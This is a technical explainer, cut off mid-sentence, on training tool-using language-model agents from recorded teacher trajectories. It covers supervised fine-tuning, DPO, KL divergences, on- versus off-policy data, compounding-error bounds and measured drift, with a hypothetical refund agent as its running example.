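# Training tool-using agents on other models' trajectories: why behaviour shifts at deployment and how to correct it

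## How tool-using agents are trained on recorded trajectories

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software. It searches a database, runs a command or opens a web page, then reads the result and chooses its next step. Developers often train such agents by imitation. A stronger model or a person carries out thousands of tasks while software logs every call and result, and another model then trains on the logs. The log of one attempt is a trajectory, the model or person that produced it is the teacher, and the model in training is the student. One large collection, *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), contains 207,489 trajectories from two teacher models working on programming tasks drawn from 20,000 real code changes. Teachers are the most common source of trajectories, but *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*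 (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also lists the agent's own exploration and groups of cooperating agents.

This kind of training causes problems at deployment, when the student acts on a history it generated itself, including its own mistakes. The logs may contain no similar histories.

### The agent loop

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the loop in a notation that fits most of this research. A task $x$ arrives, such as a bug report or a customer's request. At turn $t$ the agent writes a step $a_t$, which can hold some reasoning and a tool call or a message. The environment, meaning the tools and whatever they act on, returns a result $o_t$. The state is everything the agent can see when it chooses its next step:

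$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes step $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The loop stops when the agent issues a finishing step or reaches a turn limit. One run of the loop is called a rollout, and it produces a trajectory $\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$.

The state contains the agent's own earlier steps. So two models with slightly different habits will see different states on the same task with the same tools, and the gap can widen with every turn. (The state is normally the whole history, though some agents trim it. The research agent in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) keeps all its earlier reasoning and tool calls but drops older tool results and cuts long ones short.)

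A hypothetical refund agent for an online shop has two tools. `find_order` takes an email address or an order number and returns the matching orders, and `refund` takes an order number and pays the money back. A customer writes in about a broken kettle. The teacher model copies the email address from the message into `find_order`, gets one order back, calls `refund` with its number and tells the customer. Because the teacher never miscopies an address, it always finds the order on the first search, so the training data contains no empty search results.

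Suppose the trained student drops a letter from the address once in fifty requests. `find_order` then returns an empty list, a case that no training example covers. The student might search again or ask the customer to check the address. It might also follow the pattern it has seen thousands of times, a search and then a refund, and make up an order number. Its choice depends on what it learned before this training and on how the training generalises.

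Real recordings are rarely this clean. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) includes agent trajectories in the training data partly because they show recovery from failures. But data cleaning makes recordings more like the refund agent's. The *MiroThinker* pipeline, for example, removes malformed tool calls, and one of its training stages uses only trajectories that ended in success.

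### Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's steps

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the steps in the data. Over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of trajectories, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{m_t} \log \pi_\theta\big(a_{t,j} \mid s_t, a_{t,<j}\big)\right]$$

Here $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th of the $m_t$ tokens (word pieces) in step $t$, $a_{t,<j}$ denotes the tokens before it in that step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. A teacher token adds 0.22 to the loss if the student gives it probability 0.8 and 3.0 if the student gives it probability 0.05, so the training signal is strongest where the student would have written something else. The procedure is called behaviour cloning when the data consist of complete teacher trajectories that the student had no part in collecting.

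No tools run during this training. As *MiroThinker* describes it, the trainer places tool results collected beforehand in the context as text. The state at every turn therefore comes from the teacher's trajectory, regardless of what the student would have done one turn earlier. The refund student misspells addresses 2 percent of the time, and training penalizes this at the search step, but the next training example continues from a search that worked.

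The sum covers the agent's steps $a_t$ and leaves out the tool results $o_t$. This is called loss masking. The tool results stay in the context, but the trainer computes no loss on them, so the model doesn't learn to write them. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains agents on physics problems, distinguishes the loss mask from the attention mask, which controls what the model can read. The refund agent, for example, has to read the order record but doesn't need to write it, because the shop's database does that.

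Singhal and colleagues tested the effect of masking, which excludes tool results from the loss. They trained one model twice on 100 billion tokens that included agent trajectories, once with masking and once without, and then gave both versions the same fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with tests that check the fix, the masked version solved 37.8 percent and the unmasked one 27.5 percent. They think predicting file dumps and test logs, which are long and noisy, may take capacity away from learning the agent's own actions. Each number comes from a single training run, but they put run-to-run noise at one or two percentage points, well below the gap between the two versions. Some other groups deliberately train on tool results so that the model learns how environments react. Singhal and colleagues found only that this did not work without further adjustment.

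### Direct preference optimization

SFT has no way to use a bad example except to throw it out. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), learns from pairs: for a task $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. For an agent the response can be a single step or a whole trajectory, and in the latter case $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the agent's steps. The method compares the student with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually the student as it stood after SFT. The log-ratio

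$$h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

measures how much more or less likely a response has become since then, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over the pairs in the dataset. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how firmly the method holds the student to the reference model.

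The formula comes out of a reinforcement-learning problem: maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for that problem is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\,h(y) + \log Z(x)\,\big]$$

where $h(y)$ is the log-ratio for that best policy and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues then assume that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, a standard model of paired comparisons. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels, which is fortunate, since computing it would mean summing over every possible response. What remains is the expression inside the loss.

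At the start of training, the student equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3, the argument of $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The weight on a pair's update shrinks as the student learns to rank the pair correctly, so pairs it still ranks wrongly count for more.

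In the original DPO recipe, both responses in a pair are sampled from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *MiroThinker* does roughly the same for an agent. It collects whole trajectories from its own fine-tuned model, prefers those with a correct final answer, and adds an SFT loss on the chosen trajectories for stability. But Rafailov and colleagues expected people to prefer reusing public preference data to generating their own. When the model that produced the data is unavailable, they suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch between the two models but doesn't remove it.

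### Comparing the student's probabilities with the teacher's

Some methods do without examples of right and wrong steps and compare the two models' probabilities directly. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. In a state $s$, with teacher policy $\pi_T$, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, define them as

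$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_T(a \mid s)}$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, so it grows when the student neglects something the teacher often does. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices, so it grows when the student does things the teacher would not. In practice $a$ is a single token, but the example below treats the refund agent's whole first step as one choice. It uses invented numbers to compare two students with the same teacher.

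| | Search by email | Search by order number | Refund without searching | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Student B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Student A has settled on one of the teacher's two searches, while Student B uses both but pays out without searching 30% of the time. B is much closer to the teacher under forward KL, but A is closer under reverse KL. SFT on steps sampled from the teacher minimizes forward KL, because its loss, the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the teacher's choices, differs from forward KL only by a constant that doesn't depend on the student.

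Reinforcement learning from task outcomes needs no teacher. The student attempts each task several times, and a check such as a set of unit tests scores each finished attempt. Training then makes the steps of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. The score covers the whole attempt, so it does not show which step went wrong.

### Who produced the states, and who produced the steps

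Data are on-policy when the current student produced them and off-policy when anything else did. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* applies the words to whole methods: on-policy training samples rollouts from the student, and off-policy training imitates outputs from an outside source. For agents this is too coarse, because a training example has two parts, a state and a step to learn from in that state, and they can have different authors. Li and colleagues make the split explicit. They write the methods they compare, up to an optional regularising term, as maximising

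$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

where $p_s$ is the source of the states, $p_a$ the source of the steps, and $w$ a weight that training treats as fixed during each update. They leave DPO out, but its gradient has the same shape, with a positive weight on the chosen response and a negative one on the rejected.

| Method | Who produced the states | Who produced the steps learned from | Weight on a step |
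|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| DPO on recorded pairs | Whichever models or people wrote the pairs | The same | Positive if chosen, negative if rejected |
| Teacher corrections | Student, often mixed with the teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | Log of the teacher's probability over the student's |
| Reinforcement learning from outcomes | Student | Student | How far the attempt's score beat the average |

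With teacher corrections, the student's own actions produce the states (on-policy), but the teacher writes the steps to take from them (off-policy). DAgger is the classic algorithm for this. In the refund example, the student misspells the address and its search returns an empty list. The teacher then writes what it would do from there, perhaps searching again with the correct spelling. The teacher's own recordings could not have supplied this training example.

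*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the opposite combination, in which the student writes the steps but the states come from the expert. It cuts an expert's solution into steps, shows the student the solution up to some point, lets it write the next step and rewards similarity to the expert's step. Trained this way, the refund agent would practise writing its own second step, but always after a successful search, so it would still never encounter the empty list during training.

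Researchers also choose the direction of the KL divergence. They usually use reverse KL with the student's rollouts and forward KL with the teacher's, but Piskorz and colleagues trained models with all four combinations.

A rollout is on-policy only until the first update changes the model that produced it. *MiroThinker* therefore uses each batch of rollouts for a single update in its reinforcement-learning stage. This is slow because the trainer has to wait for fresh rollouts each time, so many systems generate and train in parallel and accept data from earlier versions of the student. *AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2026) points out that both the actions in such data and their prefixes, the text the student had already written when it chose them, come from an old policy.

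Reweighting can correct for changes in how often the student takes each action. Suppose an earlier refund student misspelled 30 percent of addresses and the current one misspells 5 percent. If the old probabilities were stored, the trainer can multiply the weight on each misspelled search by the ratio $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$, here one sixth. Reweighting single actions doesn't correct the states, so nearly a third of the rollouts in the old batch still contain an empty list. Training can fail when the current student differs too much from the old one. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports a run on data ten updates old in which a few trajectories came to dominate the updates, and reward and accuracy dropped abruptly. DPO pairs also become outdated, because even pairs sampled from the student reflect its behaviour before DPO began.

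### Why developers use recordings anyway

Cost is the most obvious reason to train on recorded trajectories. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent with 32 billion parameters using only SFT on a teacher's trajectories. It outperformed earlier agents whose data, method and code were all public, and cost about $2,000, including data generation. They estimate that reaching the performance of SkyRL, a reinforcement-learning system, cost them 26 times less. This estimate is rough because it relies on fitted scaling curves and a comparison with only one system. But reinforcement learning generally costs more because it needs live rollouts throughout training, an isolated environment for every attempt, and infrastructure to coordinate them, whereas a recorded trajectory needs an environment only once, when it is generated.

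Training on a fixed dataset is also easier to keep stable. Shen and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as sensitive to its settings and even to random seeds, and three researchers with 32 GPUs had little room for failed runs. DPO also needs less memory than the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it keeps two models in memory instead of four, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

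Access to the teacher also limits the choice of training method. Many of the strongest models are available only through an API that returns text. That is enough for SFT, but on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, a requirement that Li and colleagues say rules out closed models such as Gemini and GPT. Teacher corrections work through a text-only API, but the teacher has to answer new queries for as long as the student keeps collecting states.

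Recorded trajectories can also be reused long after they are collected. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) converted 13 existing datasets, with 1.3 million trajectories in all, into a common format of alternating actions and observations, and from there into the formats of three agent frameworks. Models trained on the converted data improved on their base models by about 20 percent on average. Singhal and colleagues reused more than a million trajectories, some from teachers that newer models had since replaced. On-policy rollouts stay useful for a much shorter time, although *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) trains a new student on stored logs from other models' reinforcement learning, without further interaction with the environment.

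Shen and colleagues think imitation largely limits a student to its teacher's performance, although they found that a student specialised in a single code repository could match or slightly exceed its teacher there. For the most capable models, which have no stronger teacher to record, they think reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve.

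## Why small imitation errors can compound over many steps

When a student is trained only on its teacher's states, how much this hurts its performance depends mostly on what happens after a mistake. Robotics researchers worked out the basic mathematics around 2010, and since 2024 theorists have shown that the worst compounding of errors occurs only under certain conditions.

### Covariate shift and compounding error

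Let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of states that a policy $\pi$ reaches over a task of $T$ steps when it chooses every step itself. Behaviour cloning trains the student on states from $d_{\pi_T}$ (here the subscript $T$ means teacher, not the number of steps), but the deployed student meets states from $d_{\pi_\theta}$. Covariate shift is the difference between these two distributions. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) also defines it this way. The shift changes how often each state comes up, but not the right step to take in a given state.

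A mistake here is any step that differs from what the teacher would do in the same state. (This definition is cleanest when the teacher is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same step in a given state.) Let $\epsilon$ be the student's average mistake rate on the teacher's states. If moving from the teacher's states to its own did no harm, the student would average $T\epsilon$ mistakes on a task of $T$ steps. Compounding error is the excess over $T\epsilon$ that arises because earlier mistakes have put the student in states it handles worse.

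Covariate shift can therefore be large but harmless. When the refund student gets an empty search result and asks the customer to check the address, it is in a situation its training data didn't cover, but it makes no further mistake. If it makes up an order number instead, its errors start to compound.

Exposure bias is the same problem at the level of single tokens. During training the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but during use it continues from its own. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. There, the environment only appends the token, while an agent's tools also return text that neither model wrote. An agent's errors can compound at both levels.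 One wrong character can spoil the rest of a tool call, and the call's result can then mislead the agent in later turns.

Poor generalisation to new tasks looks similar to covariate shift from outside, but it can make the student go wrong at the first step, because the request itself is unfamiliar. To separate the two, a developer can measure the student's mistake rate on the teacher's states from held-out tasks. A high rate points to poor generalisation. If the rate is low and the student's own rollouts still go wrong, covariate shift is the likelier cause. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, reasoned in a similar way about a learned driving policy. They ruled out too small a model, because even a linear policy could work well, and overfitting, because the error on held-out data was close to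 the training error.

Forgetting is a different problem, in which training on the recordings damages an ability the model already had. It can hurt even the first step of a task unrelated to the recordings. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, measured forgetting separately while training models on school mathematics. The models forgot little when they copied a teacher trained from the same base model, and considerably more when they copied a much stronger outside model.

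### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell proved the classical result. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy over $T$ steps. Until its first mistake, the student follows a path that the teacher would also have taken. The probability that the first mistake falls on step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, the student's mistake rate on the teacher's states at that step. After the mistake, the training error gives no information about what the student does, since it covers only the teacher's states. The proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 on every remaining step. Adding up the cases gives

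$$J(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; J(\pi_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; J(\pi_T) + T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; J(\pi_T) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ counts the chances to slip, and the other counts the steps that a slip can ruin.

Take a task of 20 steps and a mistake rate of 0.02. Assume that the student slips with probability 0.02 at each step as long as it is on track, independently of what came before, and that after one slip it gets every later step wrong. Step $t$ is then wrong with probability $1 - 0.98^t$, and the expected number of wrong steps is

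$$20 - \sum_{t=1}^{20} 0.98^t \approx 3.7$$

The bound is higher, at $0.02 \times 20^2 = 8$, because it also covers students whose mistakes all come early. A student with the same average rate could make every mistake on step one, in 40 percent of runs. If each of those runs loses all 20 steps, the average loss is exactly 8. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports that Ross and Bagnell's own worst case has this form, with a total cost of $(1-\epsilon T)J(\pi_T) + T^2\epsilon$.

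They also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the previous one. Its expected number of mistakes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}\,\big]$$

where each term is the chance that prediction $t$ is wrong. For the same numbers the sum is about 3.3. This is what happens with a sequence of yes-or-no labels if one slip makes every later label wrong until another slip flips them back.

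Growth is quadratic only while $\epsilon T$ is small. If no slip is ever repaired, doubling the task from 20 steps to 40 raises the number of wrong steps from 3.7 to 12.8, a bit less than fourfold. At 100 steps, the number is about 57. The bound of 200 is not useful there because it exceeds the number of steps in the task.

Averages like these also describe individual runs poorly. In the 20-step example, two-thirds of the runs contain no mistakes, and the other third average 11 wrong steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that runs in practice also tend to either go fine or derail badly. It treats the assumption that errors at each step are independent as a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed, and concludes that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

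### Recovery and the linear bound

If the student instead recovers from each mistake immediately, its mistake rate returns to 0.02 on the next step, and it makes $20 \times 0.02 = 0.4$ mistakes on average over 20 steps. Most real agents fall between these two cases. The table gives the expected number of mistakes for different chances of recovering.

| After a slip, the student gets back on track | Wrong steps out of 20 | Wrong steps out of 100 |
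|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.7 | 57 |
| With probability 0.1 at each step | 2.2 | 15 |
| With probability 0.5 at each step | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| At once | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Even a modest ability to recover from slips makes a large difference on long tasks. But the chance of at least one slip is the same in every row, 33 percent over 20 steps. If a single slip is enough to fail the task, such as refunding the wrong customer, recovering afterwards doesn't improve the success rate.

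Ross and colleagues also proved a linear bound. Their proof starts from the teacher doing the whole task and hands the steps to the student one at a time, from the beginning, with the teacher always finishing. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Each extra step given to the student then adds at most $u$ times its mistake rate at that step, and the sum is

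$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_T) + u\,T\,\epsilon'$$

Unlike the earlier $\epsilon$, the rate $\epsilon'$ refers to errors in the student's own states. Behaviour cloning does not directly keep this rate low, so DAgger collects teacher corrections in those states. The number $u$ depends on the task and the teacher. It stays small if the teacher can recover from a mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ if one mistake can ruin every later step. The bound is then quadratic again, even for a student trained on its own states.

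For a coding agent, $u$ is small for an edit it can undo and large for deleting the only copy of a file. A racing car that gets back to the middle of the road is in a familiar state again, but a language-model agent can't recover in the same way if its state is the whole history, as Li and colleagues define it. The misspelled search stays in the refund agent's context even after it has found the right order, so the agent can't return to a state from the clean recordings. It can only act as it would have acted in such a state, and whether it does depends on how well its training generalises.

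### When the length of the task drops out

Ross and Bagnell worked out how much a given mistake rate could hurt performance. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra started instead from the number of recorded trajectories and found that the resulting bound need not depend on the length of the task. They assumed that training uses log loss, the usual SFT loss, and that the student's policy class (the set of policies its weights can produce) contains the teacher's policy. Theorists call the second assumption realizability. The bound is strongest when the teacher is also deterministic. Rohatgi and colleagues restate the result, as does *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

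The argument treats each trajectory as a single object. Its probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for the steps and the environment's probabilities for the tool results. The environment's part is the same for every policy, so minimising the SFT loss, summed over steps, amounts to choosing the policy under which the complete recorded trajectories are most likely. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, and statisticians know how fast it converges in Hellinger distance. With $P_T$ and $P_\theta$ as the trajectory distributions of teacher and student, the squared distance is

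$$D^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\tau \Big(\sqrt{P_T(\tau)} - \sqrt{P_\theta(\tau)}\Big)^2 = 1 - \sum_\tau \sqrt{P_T(\tau)\,P_\theta(\tau)}$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no trajectory in common.

Hellinger distance suits this problem because of the square roots. For a trajectory drawn from the teacher, the average of $\sqrt{P_\theta(\tau)/P_T(\tau)}$ is $1-D^2$. Over $n$ independent trajectories the average of the product is $(1-D^2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD^2}$. A policy far from the teacher is therefore exponentially unlikely to fit the recordings as well as the teacher's own policy does. The student chooses among $|\Pi|$ policies, and allowing for a lucky fit by any one of them gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

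$$D^2 \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

If the teacher is deterministic, the chance that the student departs from it anywhere in a run is at most $2D^2$. When the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, the student's average total reward is therefore at most $2R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ below the teacher's. This bound does not explicitly include the number of steps.

With a million candidate policies, $\delta = 0.01$ and 10,000 recordings, the student departs from the teacher in at most 0.4 percent of runs, and this holds for runs of 20 steps or 200. (The numbers are only an illustration. A language model has infinitely many settings of its weights, though Rohatgi and colleagues note that standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes.)

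This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. Longer recordings contain more steps to learn from, so under these assumptions the rate of mistakes per step falls as the task gets longer, fast enough to offset the extra chances to make one.

The assumptions matter in different ways:

- **Log loss** is what makes the sum over steps equal to the likelihood of a whole trajectory. Other losses, such as the squared error or a plain count of mistakes, can depend more heavily on the horizon.
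- **A deterministic teacher** gives the fast rate, in which doubling the data halves the error. For a teacher that samples its steps, the general bound is proportional to $D$ instead of $D^2$, so halving it can take four times the data. The length still drops out.
- **Realizability** guarantees that a perfect copy exists for training to find.
- **A fixed reward range** holds for a pass-or-fail task, where $R$ is 1 at any length. If every step can cost something, $R$ grows with $T$ and the loss grows linearly.
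- **Shared weights** keep $\log|\Pi|$ from growing with the number of steps. A language model uses the same weights at every step, but a separate policy for each step would bring the horizon back in.

Foster and colleagues concluded that interaction with the teacher does not help in the worst case under these conditions, meaning that no DAgger-type method can guarantee good performance across all such problems from fewer trajectories. Interaction can still help in environments with favourable structure. The theory covers only the amount of data needed, so one method may or may not be easier to optimise than another.

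Zhang and colleagues tested this with language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on a number puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems. They made realizable teachers by training a model with reinforcement learning, then trained the original model to imitate the result. SFT matched the teacher every time. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own output, was neither more accurate nor faster. This is good evidence that long outputs alone don't make cloning fail. But the models answered each problem in a single response without tools, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a wrong step changes the next tool result.

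### When the student cannot copy the teacher

Realizability, the assumption that some policy in the student's class equals the teacher's, is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Rohatgi and colleagues call its failure misspecification and give the example of distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student. A larger network can carry out computations in one pass that a smaller one cannot. A large refund model might compare forty order records and pick the right one without writing anything down, while a small model might need to write out the comparison. If the recordings show only the right answer, SFT trains the small model to answer without writing out the comparison, even though it can't work out the answer that way.

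A small example with invented numbers shows how this makes the error depend on task length again. Suppose the teacher is deterministic and the student can learn only one of two policies, a specialist or a generalist. The specialist copies the teacher perfectly on 99 percent of tasks, but on the other 1 percent it gives each of the teacher's steps a probability of only 0.1. The generalist gives the teacher's step a probability of 0.98 on every task. The average loss per step is 0.023 for the specialist and 0.020 for the generalist, so SFT produces the generalist, regardless of task length or the number of recordings. The generalist departs from the teacher in 33 percent of 20-step runs and 87 percent of 100-step runs, whereas the specialist does so on 1 percent of tasks at any length.

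Rohatgi and colleagues express the general problem as an approximation factor $C$. If the best policy in the class lies at squared Hellinger distance $D^2_{\min}$ from the teacher, a method with factor $C$ learns a policy within $C \cdot D^2_{\min}$ of the teacher, plus a term that vanishes with more data. If the class contains the teacher, $D^2_{\min}$ is zero and $C$ doesn't matter. If it doesn't, they show that next-token training with log loss has a factor that grows at least linearly with sequence length. They also found cases where the factor is infinite, because log loss grows without limit as the policy's probability for a teacher's token approaches zero. If the teacher's probabilities are available for training, a smoothed version of the loss keeps the factor finite, with roughly linear growth.

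Rohatgi and colleagues then prove that no method that fits the policy one step at a time can do better than linear growth, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the teacher's probabilities. This includes some methods that train on the student's own states, such as an early algorithm by Ross and Bagnell that trains a separate policy for each step. Training on the student's states therefore does not necessarily avoid the limit, and they leave open whether other interactive methods can.

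The theorem has an acknowledged weakness. In the example that proves it, $D^2_{\min}$ is $2^{-H}$ for sequences of length $H$, so the student is very close to the teacher in absolute terms and only the ratio is bad. The example also uses a separate policy for each step, unlike a language model. The result for log loss alone is more worrying in practice because it holds for larger gaps, where the distance can grow with sequence length until it reaches its maximum.

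The recordings contain the information needed to avoid this growth. A different estimator, which compares the probabilities of whole trajectories under pairs of policies, keeps $C$ constant, but it requires a difficult optimisation over all such pairs. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better than the linear limit, even for a simplified class of language models.

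A student can differ greatly from its teacher and still perform well. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, a very large reasoning model, with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, on competition mathematics. The two differed by about 30 percentage points in how their response lengths were distributed and by 29 in how often they used the word "wait", but by only 5.5 in accuracy. A bound based on resemblance to the teacher counts all of these differences as errors, even when the student reaches the right answer.

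They also proved that a small student can be at a disadvantage even when there is only one decision to make. Suppose the teacher nearly always solves a problem in a way the student can't learn, and only one in every $C_\infty$ of its responses shows a way the student can learn. Any method that learns from recordings alone may then need a number of examples proportional to $C_\infty$. Compounding error is therefore only one possible explanation when an SFT student does worse than one trained on its own output.

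### Extensions to language models and agents

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) restates the quadratic bound for tool-using agents and adds a bound for students whose teacher corrects the first wrong step. The classical proof needs little change because it doesn't depend on what counts as a step.

*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent that keeps its earlier attempts in context and learns from them, treating each episode as a step. If the student errs with probability at most $\epsilon$ in each episode, the probability that its history differs from the training histories can reach about $k\epsilon$ by episode $k$, so the total error over $K$ episodes can grow with $K^2$. Training on the student's own histories removes the quadratic term, and the total then grows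 linearly with $K$.

Sriraman and colleagues weaken a different assumption, that the recordings show the behaviour the developer wants. Their teacher takes a good step with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise takes one from a noise source, and the student should do as well as the good policy without the noise. One noisy step changes the rest of a recording, and the share of clean recordings, those with no noisy steps, shrinks exponentially with length. With $\eta = 0.02$, 67 percent of 20-step recordings are clean, but only 2 percent of 200-step ones are. They prove that the number of recordings needed grows as $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ for trajectories of $H$ steps. If the noise is known and the student instead acts for itself and asks the noisy teacher at each state, the number needed grows only with $H^2$, because a bad answer at one state does not affect which state comes next.

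Sriraman and colleagues trained students to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from a teacher corrupted 20 percent of the time, and to solve mathematics problems from a teacher whose outputs were sampled very randomly. Online training clearly beat cloning on both tasks. With clean teachers, the two methods performed about equally, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that teacher noise may explain reports that on-policy distillation beats SFT even when teacher and student share an architecture, since the student's limited capacity is a less convincing explanation in that case.

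Good performance on single steps can also hide a missing skill. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) bounds failure on a compound task by the error on single skills times a coverage factor, which measures how much the states in training differ from those in a full run. It proves that any general bound must depend on the length of the chain of skills. The proof uses a policy that performs every skill in the chain correctly except the last. If training covers 20 skills evenly, this policy has a 5 percent error rate on single skills but fails every complete task.

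### What makes compounding severe

These factors matter more in combination than individually. More recordings help a student that can represent its teacher, and long tasks need not be a problem for it. If the student is too small to represent its teacher, more recordings reduce only the statistical part of the error, and the rest can grow with the length of the task, as it does for the generalist above.

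*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found experimental support for this in simulated control tasks where the student saw less than the teacher. Behaviour cloning's error grew strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's grew less, probably because the teacher could recover from mistakes. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found little growth in error when the student could represent the teacher's policy. The comparison suggests that error grows with the horizon more because of misspecification than because of a shortage of data. However, this evidence comes from control tasks, and pretraining may help a language model recover in states that its training trajectories never covered.

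How much harm the remaining mistakes do depends on how easily the agent can recover from them. A coding agent that can run tests and undo its edits may get through hundreds of steps with a mistake rate that would be unacceptable for an agent making payments. The riskiest combination is a small student, a much larger teacher and a long task with irreversible steps. More recordings of the same kind are least likely to help in that case, because they don't make the student larger or the steps reversible.

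## How far trained agents drift from their training data

Language-model agents drift away from the trajectories they were trained on, and on long programming tasks the gap widens as the task goes on. Showing that drift causes failure is harder, because a difficult task can produce both an unusual history and a failure. The best evidence about causation comes from experiments that change the history while keeping the task the same.

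### Distance between student and teacher histories

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this drift directly in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*. They used behaviour cloning from a teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to train two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to fix bugs. They then picked 10 tasks at random and collected 50 rollouts from each model. An embedding model converted the history at every turn into a vector of 4,096 numbers, placing similar histories close together.

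For each turn they drew groups of 10 rollouts, fitted a Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud) to each group's points, and averaged the Fréchet distance over pairs of student and teacher groups. The standard formula for two Gaussians with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ is

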